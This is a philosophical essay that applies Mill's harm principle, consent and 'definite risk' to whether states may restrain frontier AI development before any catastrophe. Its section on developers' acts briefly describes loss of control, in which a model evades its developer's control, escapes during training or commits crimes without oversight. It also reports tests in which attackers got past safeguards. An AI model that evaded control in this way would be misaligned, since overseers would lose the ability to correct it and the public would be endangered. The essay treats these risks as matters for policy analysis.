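# Mill's harm principle and preventive restraint of conduct that risks catastrophic AI harm

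## Mill's harm principle and the AI conduct at issue

The British philosopher John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) published the harm principle in 1859. It holds that neither society nor any individual may use force or pressure against a competent adult except to keep other people from harm. The principle became a standard starting point for liberal arguments about censorship, alcohol, sexual morality and the reach of the criminal law.

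Most familiar applications of Mill's harm principle concern harms that everyone recognises, such as assault or fraud. Building very capable AI systems is a more unusual case. Many researchers and some governments think such systems could contribute to death on a mass scale, but no such catastrophe has happened, and a company that trains or sells a system today may turn out to have hurt nobody. Stopping the company beforehand would be preventive restraint, meaning coercion used to prevent a harm that has not yet happened. Whether Mill's principle permits this depends on what the principle requires and on what the company is doing.

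### One principle, two steps

Mill, in *On Liberty*, announces "one very simple principle". It holds that "the only purpose for which power can be rightfully exercised" against the will of someone in a civilised community is "to prevent harm to others". Power here includes legal penalties and also the pressure of public opinion. A person's own good is not enough to justify either. It gives other people a reason to argue with him or plead with him, but not to compel him. The rule covers only adults in possession of their faculties. (Mill also exempted whole societies that he considered "backward"; nothing in the AI case turns on that.)

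Mill adds that compulsion is justified only if the conduct is "calculated to produce evil to some one else". "Calculated" here has its older sense of "likely", so the rule depends on what an act will probably do, whether or not the harm has happened yet.

In the essay's last chapter Mill restates the doctrine as two maxims. A person does not answer to society for actions that concern nobody's interests but his own, and other people may respond to these only with advice, instruction, persuasion or avoidance. For actions that damage the interests of others he does answer, and society may punish him, by law or by opinion, if it judges that its protection requires this. Commentators call conduct self-regarding when it affects only the agent, or others who consent, and other-regarding when it affects the interests of people who have not consented. (Mill never used "other-regarding" himself, as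 Saunders, in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*, points out.)

The proviso about what society's protection requires is easy to read past, and a good deal hangs on it. It turns the doctrine into a test with two steps:

1. Does the conduct damage other people's interests, or make such damage probable? If it does neither, the inquiry ends and the person is free.
2. If it does, would interference promote the general welfare?

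Mill holds that once conduct affects others for the worse, "society has jurisdiction over it", and only then does the effect of interference on the general welfare become open to discussion. Like a court's jurisdiction over a case, this allows society to consider interfering but does not settle whether it should.

The considerations at the second step are practical, and Mill mentions two. A person may act better when left to his own discretion than under any control society can exercise, and the attempt at control may produce greater evils than it prevents. So an opponent of a particular AI law can concede that training a dangerous model falls within society's jurisdiction and still argue, consistently with Mill, that the law would only push the work to a less careful country.

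Mill holds that only "damage, or probability of damage" to others can justify interference, but that it does not always do so. For example, someone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's loss, wasted effort and disappointment. Society allows this because people in general do better when such consequences do not deter them, and it interferes only when the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

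David Brink, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, uses the passage to separate two claims. Strong sufficiency is the claim that harm to others conclusively justifies regulation. Weak sufficiency is the claim that harm justifies it pro tanto, as a reason that other reasons may outweigh. Brink thinks Mill rejects strong sufficiency, as the competitor shows, and accepts weak sufficiency, since Mill writes that a hurtful act creates a "prima facie case" for punishment. If so, the harm principle is not enough to settle when regulation is right, and Mill needs a further principle, presumably utility, to decide. Brink describes Mill's "one very simple principle" as "over-simple".

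Some readers deny that the principle includes even weak sufficiency. Saunders, in *J.S. Mill and Market Harms*, takes it to be purely negative, meaning that it rules out every ground for coercion except harm to others but does not claim that harm is a reason to coerce. Saunders allows that Mill assumed preventing harm is often a good reason to coerce, but Mill offered no argument for this, presumably because he expected his readers to agree. Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, also classes Mill's principle as negative. A lawmaker's purpose of preventing harm can remove an objection to a law, but merely having that purpose cannot create a reason for the law.

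On Brink's reading, proof that a model endangers the public already counts in favour of restraint. On Saunders's, such proof only makes restraint open to consideration, and the case for it must rest on the good it would do. Where the danger is mass death, that good is easy to identify, so the disagreement probably matters only for much smaller harms.

### What counts as harm

Mill does not formally define harm, but he narrows the idea by saying that the interests people must not injure are those that law or tacit understanding ought to treat as rights. He adds that an act may hurt others without violating their rights, in which case public opinion may punish the offender but the law may not. Brink accordingly takes a harm to be a setback to important interests in which particular people have rights, so mere offence does not count.

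The American philosopher Joel Feinberg built the most elaborate modern version of the principle, in a four-volume work on the limits of the criminal law. As Feinberg (1986) summarises it in *Harm to Self*, conduct harms someone in the relevant sense only if it both sets back that person's interests and violates their rights. Either can occur without the other. In a case that Edwards discusses, a stranger who slips into an empty house, naps in the owner's bed and leaves no trace has violated the owner's rights without setting back any interest. A patient who agrees to an operation that goes badly has suffered a setback, but has not been wronged if the surgeon was careful and honest.

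Whether the failed competitor is harmed depends on the definition of harm. If harm requires a violated right, he is unharmed, because he had a right to a fair chance at the job but not to the job itself. Brink thinks this is Mill's best answer. Riley (1998), in *Mill on Liberty*, holds instead that the winner harms the loser by causing him perceptible damage against his wishes. On Riley's view, society leaves the winner alone because the disadvantages of interfering would outweigh the benefits. Saunders agrees and has a good argument from the text. Mill uses the competitor to show that harm is not enough to justify interference, and the example could not show that if the competitor were unharmed.

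The dispute matters for some effects of AI. If a translator loses her clients to a cheaper machine, she may have suffered no harm on the rights-based definition. On Riley's and Saunders's reading, her loss falls within society's jurisdiction, and whether society should intervene is a question of policy. Catastrophic harm, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or vast destruction, up to human extinction, counts as harm on any plausible definition, because killing people without their consent both sets back their interests and violates their rights.

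A subtler difficulty is choosing the baseline for harm, since harming someone usually means making that person worse off than in some alternative. Edwards imagines a Doctor A who maliciously prolongs a patient's fever with a drug. Had A not acted, a Doctor B would have poisoned the patient, which would have been worse. If the baseline is what would otherwise have happened, A has harmed nobody. Any AI developer can offer a similar defence, that a rival would have released an equally dangerous model anyway. Two other baselines block this defence. One, which Edwards credits to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, is the position that the act itself prevents the victim from reaching. A's drug prevents the patient's recovery, whatever B intended. The other is the position to which the victim has a moral right, and the patient has a right not to be kept ill maliciously. Developers therefore cannot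 deny harm by pointing to rivals. The point about rivals may still have force at the second step of Mill's test, as an argument that restraining one company alone would do little good.

Consent sets a further limit. Mill's protected sphere includes conduct that affects other people with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation". In Brink's example, a boxer whose nose is broken has been injured but has no complaint, because he accepted the risk. Saunders argues that Mill should have based the whole principle on consent, allowing society to intervene only to prevent non-consensual harm, regardless of whom it falls on. A business that knowingly relies on an error-prone model has accepted the risk of errors, provided that the seller did not deceive it, but the people whom an engineered disease might kill have not consented to that risk.

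### The liberty to sell

Mill does not recognise a liberty to make and sell whatever one likes, which an AI company might claim in its defence. He holds that "trade is a social act" because whoever sells goods to the public affects other people's interests, and so comes under society's jurisdiction. Governments once fixed prices and regulated manufacture on this basis. Mill thought they were mistaken because producers and sellers supply better and cheaper goods when the state leaves them free and buyers can go elsewhere. He therefore rests free trade on "grounds different from, though equally solid with" the principle of individual liberty, and considers restraints on trade wrong only because they fail to produce the intended results.

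This protection is weaker than it may sound. Mill does say that all restraint, as restraint, is an evil, and he applies this to production for trade as well as to trade itself, so a regulator still owes the producer a reason. But he also considers it undeniably legitimate in principle to prevent the adulteration of goods, require sanitary precautions, and protect workers in dangerous occupations. Whether to adopt such controls depends on how well they work.

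Brink describes this as a "free-trade exception" to the harm principle and finds it hard to see why Mill would want one. Saunders answers that it is not an exception, because the principle only protects some conduct from interference and never protected trade. Mill was even willing to let the law regulate procreation where a growing number of workers would push wages down, which would be very odd if he thought the state could not act against economic harms. Saunders seems to be right about the text, since Mill writes that free trade does not involve the principle of individual liberty.

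Some restrictions on trade do raise a question of liberty, however. Mill names the Maine Law (that state's prohibition on alcohol), the ban on importing opium into China, and limits on the sale of poisons. Each makes a commodity hard or impossible to obtain, which infringes the liberty of the buyer, not of the producer or seller. Riley explains that this is because selling is always other-regarding, while much consumption is not. In his view, people should be free to buy whatever they can use harmlessly, though the state may forbid the use of a product designed solely to injure others.

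The passage gives an AI company weak grounds for objecting to a safety rule and gives its customers stronger ones. Training a model in order to sell access to it is production for purposes of trade, so the company cannot invoke Mill's principle of liberty against the rule. It has to show that the rule will not work or costs too much. A customer who wants the model for writing software or studying chemistry can invoke liberty if the rule takes the model off the market. A rule about how the company tests or guards its model barely affects that customer, because the product stays on sale.

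Some AI work involves no trade, as when a firm trains a model only for in-house use or a laboratory gives its model away. In these cases the state has to rely on the general test of harm or probable harm. Incorporating does not exempt a firm from this test, because Mill derives the freedom to combine from each person's liberty, "within the same limits". People may unite for any purpose that does not involve harm to others.

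### What AI developers do, and how it could end in catastrophe

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* explains that general-purpose models can perform a wide range of tasks instead of a single function. Because the most capable models keep changing, legislators need a fixed marker. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on large AI developers, uses a threshold of more than 10^26 operations in training, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. The statute locates risk in a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of such a model, which covers more than sale, so a state might restrain any of these four acts.

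Training comes first. Computers process enormous amounts of data and adjust the numbers inside the model, called weights, until it performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Training affects few outsiders directly, but it creates weights that a thief can copy.

The developer may then use the model internally, for instance to write code or conduct research, before outsiders know it exists. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* reports that the California law requires developers to send the state a quarterly assessment of the catastrophic risks from such use.

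Companies usually release commercial models through a service. Customers send requests to the company's computers and receive answers, while the weights stay on those computers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California requires a published report, including a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments, before such a release. The company can refuse requests, watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw the model, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

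Publishing the weights gives up most of that control. Anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and the developer cannot recall the copies. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that this makes misuse harder to prevent and trace. The *International AI Safety Report* put published models less than a year behind the best models in late 2025.

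Any of these acts could lead to catastrophe through misuse, where people do harm with an AI system, or loss of control, where a system does harm by acting against the intentions of its developers or users. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers both. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The model might do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which is misuse, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition also covers cyberattacks, and acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, when the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. These could be misuse or loss of control, depending on whether someone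 directed the model to do them. The threshold of 50 people is far below the scale of mass death that worries people most about frontier AI.

In misuse, another person freely chooses to build the weapon, whereas loss of control need not involve any such person. This difference matters to a Millian because commentators disagree about whether the harm principle covers only conduct that itself causes or risks harm (the harm-causation reading) or permits any interference that prevents harm (the harm-prevention reading). Loss of control can also begin earlier than misuse, because a system can escape its developer's control during training or internal use. A law that applied only from the moment of sale would come too late to prevent such an escape.

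## The unsafe bridge: risk to oneself and risk to others

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill asks how far the state may go to prevent crimes and accidents. His own example of using force before any harm has happened is a person about to cross an unsafe bridge. Mill gives two versions of the example. In one, a bystander may drag the walker back, but in the other the bystander may only warn him. Because the verdicts differ, and because the walker endangers only himself in both versions, the example is a less straightforward model for stopping an AI developer early than it first appears.

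### The passage, clause by clause

In the first version, someone has "ascertained" that the bridge is unsafe, and there is no time to warn the walker. A public officer "or any one else" may then seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty". Mill's reason is that "liberty consists in doing what one desires", and the walker does not desire to fall into the river.

Mill's justification for seizing the man depends on all of these conditions. If there were time to shout a warning, the bystander would not need force, since a man who does not want to fall will stop once he knows the danger. If the man did want to fall, seizing him would frustrate his desire, and Mill would need another justification. The bystander can infer that a man who does not want to fall also does not want to cross, but only because crossing this bridge means falling.

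That last step fails when the bridge only might be unsafe. Where there is "not a certainty, but only a danger of mischief", Mill thinks the walker should be warned and then left to decide, because nobody else "can judge of the sufficiency of the motive" for taking the risk. A doctor might cross to reach a patient, while another person might refuse to cross for any sum. Mill makes exceptions for a child, for someone delirious, and for someone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

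Judging whether a motive is sufficient means comparing the hoped-for gain with the possible loss. The walker is the authority on this because both are his. Suppose the doctor's weight could bring the bridge down on a family in a boat below. He still knows best how badly he wants to reach his patient, but he has no special knowledge of what risk the family would accept and no standing to accept it for them. Mill's reason for leaving him alone no longer applies, so he is subject to the ordinary rule for conduct that endangers others.

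Mill handles drink in the same way. He thinks the law should not interfere with ordinary drunkenness, but he would place a person once convicted of drunken violence under a special restriction, with a penalty for getting drunk again even if nobody is hurt. For someone whom drink makes violent, getting drunk is "a crime against others". Glod, in *Mill's Applications of the Harm Principle*, compares this to drunk driving. Though a defender of individual liberty, he disagrees with libertarians who would charge the driver only after actual damage, arguing that drinking before driving differs in kind from drinking at home because it puts others at risk. He is still wary of prevention in general, and warns against stopping people on "the remotest chance" that they may do harm.

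### Soft paternalism

Mill's permission to seize the walker can seem inconsistent with his rejection of paternalism, the practice of restricting a competent adult for his own good. Philosophers usually explain the permission as soft paternalism, which means stopping someone only when his choice is uninformed or involuntary. Hard paternalism also overrides informed and free choices.

Feinberg developed the soft version most fully in *Harm to Self*. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that a choice can be less than fully voluntary because of duress, a mistake about a relevant fact, an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking, faulty reasoning, or too little thought. Few choices are free of all of these, so Feinberg asks only whether a choice is voluntary enough, and he raises the standard as the possible harm becomes larger and harder to reverse.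 The walker who does not know that the planks are rotten is mistaken about the most important fact and could die as a result, so his choice is not voluntary enough until somebody tells him.

Arneson thinks Feinberg is too quick to dismiss a stricter view, on which a competent adult may go ahead even when mistaken, provided nobody is coercing him. But Arneson himself leans towards allowing more interference than Feinberg does. He regards an absolute ban on hard paternalism as fanaticism when a very slight interference would spare someone an enormous loss, so he might sometimes hold back even a walker who had heard the warning.

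This dispute has little bearing on an AI developer. Feinberg respects a person's voluntary choice only where the interests of others do not "need protection from him", and Arneson points out that protecting people who have not consented is not paternalism. A law against training a dangerous model may also save the lives of the company's engineers, but the company can complain of paternalism only if the law was passed to protect them.

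### Who is on the bridge

A frontier AI company's founders and investors are in something like the walker's position, because they have heard about the danger and chosen to accept it. Its customers have also made a choice, at least about the risks of using the product. Most of the people whom a catastrophe could kill have made neither choice.

Mill's example can be extended to cover risk to others by replacing the walker with a coach. The driver has heard that the bridge may not hold but wants to press on, and his twenty sleeping passengers never agreed to cross it. He is risking his own life too, which suggests that he sincerely expects to get across, but this gives him no authority to risk theirs. Warning him is no longer enough, because he would be deciding for twenty other people, whereas the walker in Mill's example was the only person who would bear the consequences. Waking the passengers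 would help them only if the coach stopped to let them off.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes a similar case, except that the driver asks first. A taxi approaches a bridge that is opening for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing the driver, the passenger and two members of the passenger's family. Häggström compares this offer to the decision OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then faced about whether to release GPT-5. He lists three differences: nobody has a reliable probability for the AI case, the stakes are vastly greater, and Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people concerned. He thinks all three increase the obligation to hold back.

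Häggström is right about the missing permission. The other two differences are less clear, because a useful model may do a great deal of good, and someone who wants to release it can say that an unknown probability might be tiny. Häggström would not object to a manoeuvre with a 10^-30 chance of a fatal crash, so he does not think that every risk to a passenger requires the passenger's permission.

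Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, put the complaint more bluntly in a February 2026 interview with the news agency AFP. He accused governments of "a total dereliction of duty" for letting private entities "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", according to AFP's report, which NDTV published as *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic that September, likewise wrote that Anthropic and his earlier employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives", as quoted in Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026).

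Russell's revolver comparison helps show why it matters whose life is at stake. If a competent adult points the revolver at his own head, Mill's reasoning allows a bystander to warn him and perhaps no more, but if he points it at someone else, the harm principle applies before he pulls the trigger. The comparison is less helpful for thinking about the odds of an AI catastrophe, since a revolver has a known number of chambers. Mill's principle permits a government to step in, but Russell goes further and thinks it has a duty to.

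In the same interview, he also said he believed that the head of each main AI company "wants to disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would take over the company's position and investors would remove him (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by October leaders of frontier companies were themselves calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. If liberty consists in doing what one desires, a rule that binds every company at once may take little liberty from executives who want such a rule. This argument does not apply to a company that wants to press on, and restraining that company would have to be justified by the risk to the passengers.

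### Whether the public has agreed

Consent could change the case. If every passenger woke up, understood the danger and agreed to cross, a bystander who stopped the coach would be overruling twenty-one people about their own lives. Some defenders of rapid development might say that the public has in effect already agreed, by using AI or electing governments that allow it.

Using AI is weak evidence of consent to its risks. A customer who puts up with a chatbot's errors has not accepted the risk of a catastrophe, and she cannot escape that risk by closing her account, since people who have never used AI face it too. Use does not show approval either. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it grew more negative. Feinberg's sliding scale makes consent even harder to establish.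 He devised it for choices that endanger the chooser, but it seems natural to apply it to accepting a danger from someone else. Consent to a risk of extinction would then have to be about as informed and deliberate as a choice can be.

Elections are a better way to obtain consent, because a government can act for people who have no other influence over a company. Häggström thinks they could supply legitimate collective consent if AI risk were central to the campaign and voters understood it, but in August 2025 he thought neither condition was met. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres had become prominent in major American races by October 2026. This is some progress, though a debate over data centres need not be about catastrophe. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a spring 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters, in which 27% thought human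 extinction from AI likely and only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. Most of those who thought extinction likely were presumably voting on other issues. People outside the United States would die in the same catastrophe but have no vote there.

Recent polls suggest that most Americans do not willingly accept the risks of AI development. In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64% said that AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 27% thought the pace about right and 8% too slow (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September under the same title as its March survey, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 30% said American AI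 companies should stop work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down.

These figures count against the claim that the public has tacitly agreed, but they establish nothing more. Being worried about the pace of a technology is different from refusing a specific risk, and about a third of the AP-NORC sample was content with the pace or wanted it faster. If 64% had instead favoured pressing on, the other 36% would still not have consented. Mill lets a group settle by agreement whatever concerns its members jointly and "no persons but themselves", and he sees no difficulty as long as the agreement reflects "the will of all the persons implicated". A majority of the passengers therefore cannot waive the objection of the rest. By the same reasoning, majority dislike does not justify restraint. AI development falls within society's jurisdiction,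 even if it is popular, because it endangers people who have not agreed to it.

Another defence appeals to hypothetical consent, holding that people would agree if they understood what they stood to gain, such as new medicines and cheaper goods. This is a poor argument about consent, though whether a share of the gains could compensate people for the risk is a separate question of costs and benefits. For Arneson, the essence of paternalism is overriding a person's own evaluation of where her good lies. A developer who exposes people to danger because they would thank him for it coerces nobody, but he substitutes his evaluation for theirs. Feinberg would not accept their later gratitude either, since on his account only a person's present choice counts. Many people also doubt the premise. In Quinnipiac's September sample, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while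 34% expected more good.

Mill presumes, without checking, that the walker does not want to fall. But the bystander has no time to ask, almost anyone would share that desire, and acting on the presumption keeps the man out of danger. A company planning its next AI model has time to ask people what they want, opinion is divided, and acting on a presumption about their wishes would put people in danger.

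But requiring consent raises a serious difficulty. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, observes that if everyone affected by a large engineering project had to give informed consent, any one person could veto it. In Hansson's view, anything weaker than a veto is not informed consent, because it leaves people with no way to opt out. Requiring everyone's consent would have stopped most of the technical progress that made modern societies rich.

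Mill's two steps avoid this result, because lack of consent settles only the first. Societies permit ordinary driving within limits, even though it endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. Elections belong at the second step, as a fair way to decide which risks to allow without consent.

### Certainty, suspicion and a stop to warn

Mill's distinction between a known and a suspected danger still matters when the danger is to others. Nobody has ascertained that the next frontier model will cause a catastrophe, so his permission to restrain someone before warning them does not cover AI development in general. It could cover particular emergencies, such as when a company is about to publish by mistake the weights of a model that it has found can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. An official who noticed could stop the upload before contacting the company, because the company did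 not want to publish the weights.

When people only suspect a danger, Mill lets the person crossing the bridge judge whether to take the risk. Once other people are on the bridge, society has to make that judgement, and it must first ask whether the risk is definite enough to justify interfering.

Mill's reasoning also supports a stop just long enough to deliver a warning, though he does not mention one. A walker cannot weigh his motive against a danger he has not heard of, and listening takes only a minute. Mill makes much the same point about warning labels on poisons, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" what he has bought. A regulator might likewise hold up a release for a few days so that the developer can read the results of an outside test. If the developer were the only one at risk, the hold would have to end once it had read them. The stop that 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents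 preferred is more like closing the bridge until an engineer has inspected it. It could last for years and would apply to companies that already know about the danger, so a government could not defend it as a warning and would have to cite the risk to everybody else.

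## What Mill meant by a "definite risk of damage"

The phrase comes from the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, where Mill answers an objection to dividing conduct into self-regarding and other-regarding. The objection is that nobody lives in isolation, so a man who ruins himself also hurts his dependants, uses up resources that others could have shared, and sets a bad example. Mill concedes that such a man may seriously affect the people close to him and, to a lesser degree, society at large. He therefore needs to say when society may control conduct that affects other people.

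Riley's *John Stuart Mill* describes the usual interpretation of Mill's principle, on which society should not even consider regulating conduct that poses no definite risk of harm to others, though Riley notes that other interpretations are possible. If the usual one is right, an AI developer who could show that the risk from its next model was not definite would defeat the case for regulating it before anyone had weighed the benefits and drawbacks.

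### The drunk policeman and the merely drunk man

Mill's first example is a man who drinks or spends until he cannot pay his creditors or support his family. The man has violated "a distinct and assignable obligation", a duty he owes to particular people. Society may punish him for breaching that duty, but not for the extravagance. He would be just as culpable if he had diverted his family's money into "the most prudent investment". Mill makes the same point with George Barnwell, the apprentice in a popular eighteenth-century play who murders his uncle to get money for his mistress. He would still have been hanged if he had wanted the money to start a business.

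The debtor has already done damage, but Mill also allows punishment when no damage has occurred. He thinks that nobody should be punished "simply for being drunk", but that a soldier or policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty, because he has made himself unable to perform a "definite duty" to the public. Mill generalises that whenever there is "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", to an individual or to the public, the case leaves "the province of liberty" and enters that of morality or law.

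Mill contrasts definite damage, or a definite risk of it, with "merely contingent" or "constructive" injury. (Lawyers call something constructive when the law treats it as existing although it does not exist in fact.) Conduct does only constructive injury to society if it breaches no specific duty to the public and causes no perceptible hurt to any assignable individual except the agent. Mill has in mind cases like a man who drinks away his evenings and would otherwise have been a more useful citizen. Society loses something by his drinking, but nothing it had a right to demand from him, and Mill thinks it can bear the inconvenience "for the sake of the greater good of human freedom".

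An AI developer could not rely on Mill's exemption for "merely contingent" injury just because a catastrophe would depend on several things going wrong. The damage that a drunk policeman might do is also contingent, since his shift may pass without incident, but Mill would still punish him for being drunk on duty. Constructive injury stays within the province of liberty because nobody was entitled to the benefit that society has lost, but people are entitled not to be killed. Mill also calls constructive injury an "inconvenience", a word that does not fit mass death.

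Mill would place a special restriction, "personal to himself", on a man once convicted of drunken violence. If the man committed another offence while drunk, he would also receive a heavier sentence than usual. Only his earlier conviction distinguishes him from other drinkers. He holds no public office and has taken on no special duty, and nobody can say whom he might hit.

### Four meanings of "definite"

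Mill never defines "definite". It cannot mean "certain" here, as it often does in everyday speech, since a certain risk of damage would just be damage. Mill does write elsewhere of "probability of damage", but he would presumably still punish the policeman if only one drunken shift in fifty led to any trouble, so he cannot require that damage be more likely than not. Requiring probable damage would also leave a company as free to release a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone as a man is to get drunk at home, which is very hard to believe. Brink observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Mill requires only a risk and sets no threshold for it. Brink presumes that the threshold should fall as the harm grows.

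The text better supports reading "definite" as "specific". Two sentences before the phrase about risk, Mill writes of a "definite duty", by which he means a duty with a fixed content, since he can hardly mean a probable duty. In the same sense, a definite risk would be a risk of identifiable damage, arising in a way that one can describe. The drunk policeman poses such a risk, because everybody knows what he is there to prevent, but the spendthrift who slightly reduces "the general resources of the community" does not.

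But specificity cannot explain why Mill treats the convicted drinker differently from the ordinary one, since a drunken assault by either is equally easy to describe. It also leaves unclear whether the risk of extinction is definite. The death of everyone is a fully specific outcome, but accounts of how it might happen range from precise to very vague. Someone who warns that a model can guide a novice through making a particular toxin has described a definite risk in this sense, unlike someone who warns only that cleverer machines are bound to end badly.

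Perhaps "definite" instead means tied to an assignable victim or duty. That fits the debtor, who has creditors, and the policeman, who has a post. It does not fit the convicted drinker, because every other drinker shares his duty not to assault anybody, and Mill leaves them alone. Oddly, on this reading, a small chance of killing everyone has the most assignable victims possible, since it threatens every living person, while a gas leak that would kill some unknown resident of a large city has none until it happens. It would be absurd to leave the gas company free for that reason, and Mill avoids this by including damage "to the public".

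Brink finds a related difficulty in public goods, such as national defence. One person's failure to contribute affects each of the others so little that it hardly seems to breach an assignable obligation to any of them. A company could argue similarly if its model added only slightly to a danger that many companies were creating together. Mill could answer from the same chapter, where he lists a duty not to injure others and a duty to bear one's share of the "labours and sacrifices" of defending society from injury. He allows society to enforce both, so a company does not escape control just because its contribution to a common danger is small.

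The remaining possibility is that a risk is definite when there is good evidence for it. This reading best explains the case of the convicted drinker, whose record is evidence about him in particular. It also matches Mill's language in the fifth chapter, where the authorities may stop someone "evidently preparing to commit a crime" and a bystander may seize the walker only if the bridge has been "ascertained" to be unsafe. In the policeman's case, what people already know about drink and police work is enough evidence, so no one needs to look up his record.

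On this reading, the size of a risk is separate from how well established it is. Astronomers who had tracked an asteroid for years might put its chance of hitting the Earth at one in a thousand, which would be a small but definite risk. Someone who had just read an alarming novel might put the chance of a robot uprising at one in two, but would have no evidence for so large a risk. Whether a small chance of killing everyone is definite therefore depends on the reasons for believing in it.

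Good evidence of harm is not enough to make a risk definite, since there might be excellent evidence that idle people make a country poorer, and Mill would still call that injury constructive. On the most plausible interpretation, which combines two of these ideas, a risk is definite if there is good evidence that the conduct could cause some identifiable damage, and if the damage would be to interests that other people have a right to. This is a reconstruction, and the ordinary drinker remains a difficult case for it. Police records could show that a certain share of drinkers become violent, which is evidence of a sort against all of them. Mill would probably answer that this is evidence about drinkers as a group, and very weak evidence about any particular drinker.

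A developer could give the same answer, since its new model has no record and the evidence concerns AI in general. But Mill's policeman can be punished for being drunk on duty even if he has no record, because his position makes his drunkenness dangerous and the public relies on him to stay sober. Whether a developer is more like the policeman or the first-time drinker depends on how much is known about what such models can do and how many people a failure would affect.

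### Whether a risk is itself a harm

Mill assumes that society may act against a risk that might come to nothing. Later philosophers have asked why. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, imagines that Shooter plays a round of Russian roulette by pointing a revolver at her sleeping housemate, Target. The gun does not fire, and Shooter never plays again. If Target never finds out, philosophers call this a pure risk. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, defines a pure risk as one that does not lead to the harm it threatens and is unknown to the people exposed to it.

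Almost everyone agrees that Shooter acted badly, but they disagree about whether she harmed Target. If she did, the harm principle easily applies, because she harmed Target whether or not the gun fired. Otherwise, any case for restraining her has to rest on the harm that might have followed.

The answer also matters in law. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, note that courts and scholars often describe harm as a general requirement of tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argues that if tort and criminal liability depend on harm, exposing someone to risk, in the sense of a statistical frequency, should be neither a tort nor a crime.

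Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, holds that risk is a harm. As Rowe presents her argument, people have a legitimate interest in avoiding risks they would prefer not to run, and anyone who imposes such a risk damages that interest and so leaves them worse off. On this account, a company that trained a dangerous model would already have harmed everyone who did not want to run the risk, even if nothing ever went wrong.

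Bowen replies that people usually want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid injury. He gives the example of Dan, who wants snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. If it snows but Dan never goes skiing, getting the snow he wanted has done him no good. By the same reasoning, frustrating Target's wish not to be at risk does her no harm if the gun does not fire. Some people may want to avoid risk for its own sake, but Bowen points out that Shooter's conduct is just as objectionable if Target is not one of them. Zhou defends the desire-based view in *Undesirably risky affairs* but acknowledges that it is widely unpopular.

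Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, appeals to autonomy instead. A person leads an autonomous life by choosing among a range of acceptable options, and risk can take some of these away. He compares risk to a trap on a path. Even if nobody steps in it, walking there is no longer an acceptable option, and Oberdiek counts that loss as a harm, though not a material one. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, objects that this misdescribes the worst cases. Someone who fires at a man in a coma takes no option from him, but still does him a serious wrong. Bowen makes the same objection about babies and Target, who is asleep and choosing nothing.

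It is also unclear how Oberdiek's view would apply to a risk of human extinction. A trap closes one path and leaves others open, whereas people face this risk whichever path they take. One could say either that it has closed no path in particular or that it has made every path unsafe.

Placani argues that Shooter damages Target's dignity. In her view, making someone the target of a possible injury without her consent treats her as less than an equal, and that sets back one of her interests whatever happens next. In one of Placani's cases, a daughter takes aim at her mother, and a passing car blocks the shot. Placani thinks the mother is already worse off. Rowe answers that the insult does not depend on any real danger. If Beth points a revolver at Adam, believing it holds a bullet when she has loaded a blank by mistake, she shows him the same contempt but exposes him to no objective risk.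 So if the contempt is a harm, it is a different harm from the risk. Placani's argument is also of limited use against AI developers, because she defends it only for people who intend harm. She allows that reckless and negligent risks can offend against dignity too, but does not work out which ones do.

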